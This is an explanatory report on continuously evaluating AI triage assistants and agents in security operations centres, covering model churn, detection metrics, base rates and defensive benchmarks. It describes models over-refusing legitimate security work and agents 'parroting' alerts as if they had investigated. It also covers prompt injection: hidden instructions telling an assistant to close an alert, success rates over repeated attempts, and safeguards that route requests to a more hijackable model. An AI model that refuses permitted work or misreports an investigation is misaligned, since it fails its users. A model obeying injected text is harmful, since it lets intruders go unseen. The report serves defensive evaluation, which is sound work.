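# Continuous evaluation of AI in enterprise security when the models keep changing

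## AI in enterprise security and the ways its models change

Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to defend their computer systems, and they also have to defend the AI systems that their staff and customers use. Much of this AI consists of language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and write it. Companies usually pay a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model rather than building their own. The provider replaces its models every few months and sometimes changes the service in between.

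Continuous evaluation means testing the system again after each change and monitoring it between tests. Once the provider has replaced the model, test results from the old model may not apply to the new one. This matters a good deal in security because an assistant that no longer recognises one type of attack closes the alert without producing an error message, and nobody looks at the alert again.

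### Two roles for AI in security

A company's security operations centre (SOC) watches its networks and computers for attacks and responds to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides this work into detection, analysis and response. During detection, firewalls and other monitoring software raise an alert when they find the pattern of a known attack or a departure from normal behaviour. Analysis starts with triage, in which a junior analyst judges whether the alert is genuine and how serious it is, closes the false alarms and passes the rest to more experienced colleagues. During response, the team contains the attack, removes the attacker and restores the affected systems.

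Work piles up at triage. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe analysts who receive so many false alarms that they struggle to pick out the real threats, and junior staff who burn out and leave. They argue for language models largely because of this overload. A model can read every alert and gather its background, leaving people free to investigate the cases that need it.

Defenders use several kinds of AI. Classifiers, models that only sort items into categories, filter malware and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). A language model can triage alerts or summarise them for an analyst. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. An investigation agent might search the logs for other activity by the same user, look up an internet address and then recommend that the team disconnect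 a laptop.

AI systems also need protection. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, treat defending agents and using them for defence as lines of research that inform each other. Much of the concern is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if the company had written them. Xu and colleagues trace this weakness to a failure to separate instructions from content. The model receives both as text, and nothing reliably distinguishes them.

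A security control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, whether or not it uses AI. Two kinds are specific to AI systems. A guardrail is a filter, often a small model, that screens what an AI system receives or produces. Tool permissions determine what an agent may do and when a person has to approve it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 2026 include an example of each. From 5 August, companies on its enterprise plan could have Claude hold each covered prompt until their own security server allowed or denied it. From 10 September, Anthropic's hosted agent service could evaluate each tool call, then run it, deny it or pause for approval.

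A triage assistant has both roles. Defenders use it, but attackers write much of what it reads, such as phishing emails, file names and lines in logs. A company therefore has to find out both whether the assistant recognises attacks and whether an attacker can manipulate it into not reporting them.

Researchers and vendors measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A test suite is a collection of cases with known right answers that a company runs against its own system. It is usually more specific to the company than a benchmark, because it can include the company's own alerts and past incidents.

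### The system configuration

The model is only one part of what a company runs. The whole is the system configuration, which consists of the model version together with:

- the prompts, including the standing instructions that precede every request
- the tools that the system can call, and its permissions to use them
- the documents that the system retrieves for the model to read, such as a list of critical servers
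- the filters on what goes in and what comes out
- the software libraries that connect these parts.

A change to any of them can alter the system's behaviour while the model's name stays the same. On 7 October 2026, for instance, Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in its hosted agent service to reduce the risk that agents leak data. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appears only in the output of another tool does not count. If an investigation agent reads its alerts through such a tool and tries to open a suspicious link in one of them, it now gets an error unless the company's software also puts the link into a user message. The restriction is sensible, but it could make an agent worse at investigating phishing even though the model has not changed.

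The model that answers a request is not always the one the company chose. Models sometimes refuse requests on safety grounds, which is a problem in security because a defender's question about malware can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic offers a beta setting that switches to a different model after a refusal. In the default mode, which it added in July, Anthropic recommends the substitutes. A company that uses this setting has at least two models to test.

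*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, includes version control, supply-chain security, evaluation and change management in all four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. RAND repeats them deliberately, reasoning that each phase needs the same safeguard in a different form. A company should therefore keep a record of the whole configuration with every test result, because a later reader cannot tell from a score filed only under a model's name which prompt, tools or filters produced it.

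### Four kinds of change

Changes reach a company in four ways, which differ in how much warning it gets and whether it can refuse.

The simplest case is an announced new version. The provider releases a model and keeps the old one available, so customers can move when they are ready. A company can stay on the old model by requesting a pinned version, which has a fixed, dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A name without a date, or one that ends in "latest", may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model. Not every user gets a choice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), that model became the default on the Free and Pro plans on the day of its release, so employees who used the default setting on those plans were switched to a different model that day.

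Even when a company chooses to switch models, more than the model tends to change. When Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, it warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break. Requests that set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can now fail. The new version also reasons before answering by default and divides the same text into more tokens, the units by which providers measure and charge for text. A company that switches may have to adjust its settings, tools and prompts on the same day, and if the system then performs worse, any of these changes could be the cause.

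When a provider retires a model version, customers have to switch even if they pinned it, because the dated name stops working too. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but each retirement date it has announced since December of that year fell only 60 to 62 days after the notice. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November. The replacement it recommended, Sonnet 5.5, had been released two days before the notice.

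OpenAI gives more notice for most models, with at least six months for those in general release and three for specialised variants. Preview models, which include some security models, may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can migrate quickly. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave 88 days' notice that gpt-5.5-cyber-preview would shut down on 1 February 2027. OpenAI's *Changelog* has an entry on the same date for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software vulnerabilities. When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers also lose any variants they have trained from it.

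A silent change is one that the provider has not announced. The best-documented recent example is from spring 2026 and involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the assistant's system prompt to make its answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Two earlier changes had already caused problems for other groups of users. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first its internal tests did not reproduce the problems, and it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

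InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the three changes at fault were in the product around the model, not in the model or its API. Pinning a model version would therefore not have protected customers of the finished product, though customers who called the model from their own software with their own prompts would have been unaffected. Claude Code is a coding tool, but many security products also consist of a vendor's prompts around another firm's model. Buyers of such products may have to detect changes by testing them repeatedly themselves.

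Companies also change the configuration themselves. Someone rewords a prompt, connects a new source of logs, widens a permission or updates a library, and may not think of this as a change to the AI. Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Python library on 20 August 2026 and version 2.0 on 21 October, and each had changes that could break existing code. Sometimes a provider's deadline forces the change. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts, so customers had to move that text into their own code. It set the same date for Evals, which customers could use to test their systems, and directed them to another product, so a team that relied on both had to move its prompts and replace its testing tool at the same time.

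### The pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one index of general capability and records which model leads it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is smaller than the uncertainty in the index. It says a stricter rule would make several leads moderately longer, though that would not much alter the pattern of frequent changes.

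Companies don't have to use the leading model, so a single provider's releases are a better guide to the model changes a customer faces. Anthropic released new models on eight dates in the six months to early December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Claude models released | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
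| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 33 |

The average gap is about three weeks. A customer that stays with one line of models sees fewer changes, but they are still frequent. Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. A three-month evaluation of Opus 5 would have ended after Opus 5.5 was released.

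Other providers have kept a similar pace. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology blog, lists three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It also repeats Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safety blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If that reduction holds for security work, it could matter more to a SOC than a gain in general ability, because a triage assistant can't help with an alert it refuses to discuss.

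### An example company

Suppose a company's triage assistant reads 10,000 alerts a day. Of these, 20 come from real intrusions and 9,980 are harmless, so the base rate, the share of cases that are real attacks, is 0.2%. The assistant either passes each alert to an analyst or closes it. It runs on a pinned model, version A, and has a prompt the company wrote, read-only access to the logs, a store of past incidents, and a guardrail that screens incoming text for injected instructions.

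The provider has released version B, and the company must decide whether to switch. Version A still works, but the provider will eventually retire it. The company needs to know how many of the 20 real alerts and how many of the 9,980 harmless ones each version would pass on to analysts.

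## What it means for a security control to be effective

Versions A and B of the triage assistant will both close some alerts that come from real intrusions and pass some harmless alerts to analysts. It is easy to reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, so the company has to measure both.

### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

Every alert ends up in one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a real intrusion that the assistant flags, meaning that it passes the alert to an analyst. A false negative (FN) is a real intrusion that it closes. A false positive (FP) is a harmless alert that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless alert that it closes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

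- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real attacks that the control catches.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are real attacks.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either precision or recall is low. It is popular because it turns two numbers into one, but it gives a false positive the same weight as a false negative. In a SOC, a false positive that takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time could therefore count as much as a false negative that leads to the loss of the company's customer database.

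Accuracy, the share of all cases that the control gets right, is even less useful here. An assistant that closed every alert would correctly handle 9,980 of the 10,000 alerts a day, for an accuracy of 99.8%, but would catch no intrusions.

Recall is calculated only from real attacks, and the false positive rate only from harmless cases, so neither changes merely because attacks become rarer. Precision and F1 use both groups, so they depend on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are attacks.

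### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains how much base rates matter for security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. People tend to ignore the base rate, in this case how common the disease is, when they estimate such probabilities, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

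The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson considers a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and raises one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 events, it produces 100 false alarms a day and its precision is about 2%. Recall affects precision much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that a buyer should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, rather than with the number of harmless events.

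He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he turned to studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. That is indirect evidence from a different kind of work, but it fits the overload that Habibzadeh and colleagues describe in SOCs.

The triage assistant has an easier task than Axelsson's detector, because other software has already flagged its 10,000 alerts as suspicious. Its base rate of 0.2% is 100 times that of Axelsson's detector. Suppose in tests, version A has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, while version B has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 3%.

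| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions flagged per day, out of 20 | 19 | 19.2 |
| Harmless alerts flagged per day, out of 9,980 | about 200 | about 299 |
| All alerts flagged per day | about 219 | about 319 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| F1 on the company's own alerts | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| F1 on a test set that is half attacks | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On average, version B catches one more intrusion every five days, and analysts read about 500 more harmless alerts in that time. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, the two versions score almost the same, with version B slightly ahead at 0.965 against 0.964. This is because one more attack caught per hundred offsets one more false alarm per hundred. In practice, the company sees 499 harmless alerts for every intrusion, so an extra percentage point on the false positive rate adds far more alerts than an extra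 point of recall.

A headline F1 score is therefore of little use to a company without the proportion of attacks in the test. It is better to ask the vendor for recall and the false positive rate separately, with the number of cases behind each, and to put the company's own base rate into the formula. Both rates apply to the company only if the test cases resemble its own. Axelsson questioned whether this kind of resemblance held in a large evaluation that used simulated network traffic, run for DARPA, the American defence research agency. The testers varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the harmless traffic, and he suspected that this made the false positive rates artificially low.

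The company should also check whether version B is better at telling attacks from harmless alerts or just flags more of both. Most detectors have a threshold that trades recall against false alarms, and a prompt such as "escalate if in doubt" can have a similar effect on a language model. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at different thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the company adjusts version A to flag alerts more readily until its false positive rate is also 3%, and its recall then reaches 96%, changing the settings has achieved as much as switching to the new model.

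### Attack success and repeated attempts

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well the assistant recognises attacks on the company. For attacks on the assistant itself, such as hidden instructions to close an alert, testers usually report an attack success rate. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. However, an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. The rate within k attempts accounts for this by measuring the share of attack goals achieved at least once in k tries.

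If an attacker makes k independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. An attacker could make those 100 attempts in a minute by emailing 100 employees, if the same assistant reads all the alerts that the emails set off.

Anthropic reported results in this form in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that presents its tests of the new model, dated 1 September 2026. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

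| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, whose rate per attempt is tiny, but not the gaps in the other two rows. With more attempts, the formula can be badly wrong. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100 attempts, where the formula predicts 99%.

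One reason is that an average rate hides differences between targets. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts in each scenario would still break only one of them. Another test in the September card had a similar result. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but it failed in nine of them.

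Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which raises their success rate. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time over a conversation, where the attacker could rephrase and escalate. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, so a company can't reliably work out one figure from the other. In live use, repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice and block the attacker. The formula is useful for showing how small probabilities add up, but a company that needs the rate for 100 attempts has to measure it by running that many.

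Many published figures leave out the number of attack attempts. A comparison by VentureBeat in spring 2026 found that Anthropic reported attack success by number of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini. Gray Swan now tests models from many developers with the same method. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these were 15 different attacks, so the figures don't cover an attacker who keeps refining a single attack.

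A model's failure rate also depends on the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. Its average failure rate was 3.77% when the attack was hidden in material that it read through a tool, which is the kind a triage assistant mostly faces. Neither figure is the probability of a breach at a particular company, which also depends on who attacks it and what other defenses it has. Even a long run of failed attacks proves little about a better attacker, as Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, pointed out about a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed.

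### A component and the whole defence

A company can test the model, the guardrail and the permissions separately, but an attacker has to get past the combination. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing the model with and without safeguards on 129 web-browsing scenarios that contained hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none when Anthropic added a filter on what the model read and a classifier that could block dangerous actions.

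The zero is encouraging, but it applies only to that set of attacks. A determined attacker would look for instructions that get past the filter and lead to an action the classifier labels normal. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% get through both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. The company can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing with both layers switched on.

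Layers of security can also weaken each other. Axelsson asked in 2000 how anyone could be sure that a combination of security measures did not lower a system's overall security. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, a control against misuse sent most requests to a model that was easier to hijack. A safety classifier screens for requests that could help with hacking, and when it flags one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests in this test. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of those and against none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

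The 369 requests had already passed the classifier, so they may also have been easier to resist. But the results for other models support the same conclusion. The attack success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test rose from 0.56% in July, without the switch to an older model, to 2.68% in September, with the switch in place. The rate against Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such switch, stayed at about 0.3%. In the competition-based test from the table, however, the older model was no easier to attack, so the effect depends on the attacks as well as the configuration. Xu and colleagues note that most research still examines the language model and that few studies assess the security of the whole agent.

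An agent's permissions can matter more than the quality of its filter. Suppose filter X misses 2% of injected instructions, and its agent can disable employees' accounts without approval. Filter Y misses 10%, but its agent can only read logs and make recommendations. X is the better filter, yet the company using Y is better protected against an attacker who wants to lock out its staff. Willison similarly says he would not deploy a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

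Giving the triage assistant read-only permissions does little to stop an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The attacker only needs the assistant to close an alert, which is one of its normal tasks. To limit the damage, the company could have an analyst check a sample of closed alerts, or bar the assistant from closing any alert about a critical server by itself.

### Over-blocking and unfinished work

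A guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall and an attack success rate of zero, but it makes the system it protects useless. Over-blocking is the share of legitimate requests or tasks that a control stops. For a guardrail, this is the false positive rate. A model can also over-block without a guardrail, by refusing work it should do.

Suppose the guardrail in front of the triage assistant wrongly blocks 1% of harmless alerts, or about 100 a day. If the company sends these to analysts, they add to the 219 alerts that version A already flags, an increase of nearly half. If the company discards them, an attacker can hide a real intrusion by adding text that looks like a prompt injection, because the guardrail will then remove the alert before anyone has judged it. A test of the guardrail should therefore track what happens to each blocked alert.

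A model can look safe simply because it refuses security work. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models a set of hacking exercises and a set of defensive investigations based on security logs. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of the hacking exercises before using any tools, but refusals affected only 5 of 93 runs of the defensive investigations. An overall refusal rate would hide the fact that a company could use this model to investigate alerts but not to test its own defences.

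Developers increasingly report both how often a model refuses malicious requests and how often it completes legitimate ones. In a test with 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests to a coding agent, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and completed 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and completed 99.7%. Which is better depends on who can send requests to the system. A SOC whose only users are its own analysts has less reason to worry about malicious requests and more to lose from refusals of legitimate requests.

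The same principle applies to prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and rewards them for resisting the attack and finishing their original task (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). OpenAI said that its measures of unnecessary refusal did not change as resistance improved. A company can score its triage assistant in a similar way by taking the record of a real intrusion and hiding in it an instruction to close the alert. The assistant passes only if it ignores the instruction and flags the intrusion. It fails if it stops with an error or refuses to read the record, because the intruder would still be in the network.

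### Time and cost

Recall is the same whether an analyst sees an intrusion after ten minutes or ten days. Time to detect is the interval between the start of an attack and when the defenders recognise it. It includes the wait in the analysts' queue, which a test of the assistant alone leaves out.

Suppose analysts need ten minutes for each flagged alert and have 40 working hours a day between them, enough for 240 alerts. They can read everything that version A flags, but version B flags 319 alerts a day, which leaves 79 unread. If the analysts work through them in order, the queue grows by about a third of a day's work each day, and after two weeks a new alert waits more than four days. If they instead pick 240 at random each day and never return to the rest, they read about 75% of the real alerts that version B flags. They would then find 14 or 15 intrusions a day, even if they recognise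 every real intrusion they read. That is fewer than the 19 they would find under version A, although version B has the higher recall.

An average time to detect leaves out intrusions that nobody ever notices, so a control that catches only obvious attacks can have an excellent average. The company should report the number of missed attacks alongside it.

The cost per case should likewise cover the whole process. Kassianik and colleagues include the cost of the model and of paid lookups, such as checking who registered an internet address. In their defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% and cost $2.98 per 1,000 points, while GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 81.4% and cost $7.70. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. Doubling the budget for each question raised the score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, only from 73.0% to 73.9%. These figures leave out the cost of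 the computers that store and search the logs and of the time analysts spend reviewing the results.

In triage, analysts' time can easily be the largest cost. If an hour of it costs $60, each flagged alert costs $10 to read, and version B adds about $1,000 a day. Since it catches one more intrusion every five days, each extra intrusion caught costs about $5,000, provided the company hires enough people to read the extra alerts. That could be worth paying if a missed intrusion typically leads to a stolen database, but not if other controls would have stopped most of those intruders an hour later.

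## What benchmarks of AI in security operations measure

Looking up the scores of versions A and B on a public benchmark is faster than testing them on the company's own alerts. Several groups have published benchmarks of defensive security work since 2025. These benchmarks differ mainly in how much the model has to find for itself. In the easiest format, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a document, and in the hardest, it searches raw logs for an attack that nobody has pointed out.

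### Questions about a document

An analyst who finds a suspicious program can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) has 609 questions about malware based on such recordings. In a simplified example, the model must pick the Windows function call that most strongly suggests process injection, a trick for running malicious code inside a legitimate program. Another 588 questions are based on 45 threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. Meta's Llama models may have a slight advantage because Llama models drafted most of the questions, though security experts checked them.

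A question can have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. This strict scoring keeps results low, because a model that finds three of four right options gets no credit. Deason and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, which answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly. The models got 43% to 53% of the threat intelligence questions right when they saw the reports as images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they received the text. Random guessing would score below 5% on either set.

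These scores predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Some early copies of the results also contain errors caused by a bug in the malware benchmark's code. Microsoft staff found the bug, and the developers corrected the scores in October 2025.

The format leaves out much of an analyst's job. The model receives the right document and a question that implies there is something to find, so it never has to choose where to look or decide that an alert is harmless.

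### Searching and judging logs

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected the logs in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a fact connected with another alert in the same attack. The model writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and has up to 25 steps to reach an answer. It also has to work out what the tables contain. In one case, the shortest route was to look up a user's ID and use it to find the account's security identifier. GPT-4o took a longer route through two email logs and still got the right answer.

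A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it includes the result of the second-to-last step, the result of the step before that adds 0.16, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so 0.606 doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 solved 61% of the questions. The benchmark also partly measures skill at SQL, since models whose queries ran without errors more often had much higher scores (correlation 0.86). That skill matters less to a company whose assistant uses ready-made searches.

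*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, which gives models the logs directly, with no search tools. The researchers recorded 25 of its 51 scenarios on their own Windows and Linux machines and took the other 26 from a public DARPA dataset. In one task the model judges whether an alert is a real attack. In the others it looks for stolen data, ways an attacker has kept access, or lateral movement (spreading from one computer to another). Some models can't read long logs all at once, so the test splits them into chunks. The table gives the results for judging alerts from a condensed version of the logs.

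| Model | Own recordings: attacks caught, of 5 | Own recordings: harmless chunks flagged, of 21 | DARPA data: attacks caught, of 5 | DARPA data: harmless chunks flagged, of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 18 | 5 | 116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 18 | 5 | 115 |

A model gets credit for catching an attack if it flags any chunk of that attack's log, while every harmless chunk it flags counts as a separate false positive. The Gemini models flagged about 80% of the harmless chunks in the DARPA data. Their perfect recall is therefore weak evidence that they can detect attacks, since a program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would also catch nearly every attack.

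The models did best at detecting data theft. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both thefts in the DARPA data without a false alarm. Lateral movement was hardest to detect, and the best model found only 7 of 19 instances in the same data.

### From an alert to evidence

A triage assistant can reach the right verdict for a poor reason. If most alerts about stolen credentials are genuine, it will usually be right if it calls them all genuine without investigating. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services call a related failure alert parroting, in which an agent restates the alert as if it had investigated. Their benchmark, *SIR-Bench*, measures both the verdict and the new evidence the agent finds. They derived its 794 cases from 129 patterns in real incidents by varying details such as names, regions and techniques.

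The following case uses the benchmark's steps, but its details are invented. It involves a leaked access key, the credential a program uses to log in.

1. The developers start from an anonymised record of a real incident. Their software sets up a similar cloud environment, with stored files and with roles, which are sets of permissions that a user can take on.
2. From a separate account, the software carries out the attack. It logs in with the leaked key, takes on a role in a second account, lists the stored files, copies some of them to an outside address and creates a new user. CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, logs these steps.
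3. The software matches the steps to log entries and drafts a list of expected findings. A security engineer corrects the list and a second engineer reviews it. Suppose it has five findings. The alert already contains one, that someone used the key from an unfamiliar address. The other four are novel, meaning that the agent has to search for them: the role, the list of files, the copied data, and the new user that lets the attacker return.
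4. The agent receives the alert. It searches CloudTrail, checks the permissions and writes a report with a verdict.
5. If the verdict is "real attack", the triage decision is correct. A program then compares the report with each expected finding. If the report mentions the role and the copied data but not the list of files or the new user, the agent has found two of the four novel findings, or 50%.

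An agent that repeated the alert and called it a real attack would also pass on triage, but would score zero on novel findings. This matters because if the report leaves out the new user, the analyst who takes over may disable the leaked key but leave the attacker with another way in.

The program compares texts with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, and counts a score above 0.42 as a match. It is fast and gives the same result every time, and it agreed with human annotators in 91.3% of cases. However, it can't recognise a paraphrase that uses different words, and it would probably accept "the stolen key did not assume the backup role" as a match for "the stolen key assumed the backup role".

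Amazon's own agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 harmless cases. For comparison, Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. But the analysts' figures come from operational records, which cover different cases and people working under time pressure, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is better than an analyst on the same alerts.

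The agent's reported overall score for novel findings, 41.9%, must be too high. It is the same as the agent's score for unauthorised access, and the scores for the three other types of attack were lower, between 18.0% and 35.7%. Weighting the categories by their number of cases gives about 34%. The agent scored lowest on malicious files because CloudTrail doesn't record what happens inside a server, so much of the evidence is missing from the logs. As of April 2026, Begimher and colleagues planned to release the benchmark but hadn't yet done so, and other researchers can't check these results without the cases.

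### Hunting without an alert

In threat hunting, analysts search for attacks that have not set off an alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests this by giving models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hints. The models must find the malicious events with SQL queries and submit the exact time of each. The attacks come from 106 recorded procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised.

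Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models, finding 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Chona and colleagues set the pass mark for unsupervised use at 50% recall for every tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods by purpose. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and none of the other four models reached it on any.

A larger run with 11 models produced a figure that looks much better. Security Today (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, from 25% for collecting data to 63% for preparing an attack's resources, so it still missed more than half on average. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the same model found 4.49% of the individual flags. The two figures evidently measure different things. The 4.49% probably understates how well the model would do in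 practice, because a single attack can leave hundreds of similar log entries and an analyst may need only a few of them to recognise it.

Each hunt allowed 50 queries, but some models stopped early, treating the hunt as complete. This weakness matters because a hunter cannot tell how many malicious events remain.

The benchmark's correct answers come from rules written in Sigma, a public format for rules that detect attacks in logs. Ordinary software running the same rules should therefore find many of the events that the models missed. The benchmark is a poor guide to how well the triage assistant works, because the assistant handles alerts that such software has already raised.

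### Whether cost changes the ranking

Kassianik and colleagues took their defensive investigations from a public competition by Splunk, which makes log-search software. They used 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total, and a model loses points for each hint it needs. Their hacking exercises came from Cybench, a set of 39 challenges. The figures below come from their main runs in 2026, which had a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

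| Model | Defence: points earned | Defence: cost per 1,000 points | Attack: challenges solved | Attack: cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 76.2% | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 65.8% | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $4.70 | 9.4% | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 0% | none solved |
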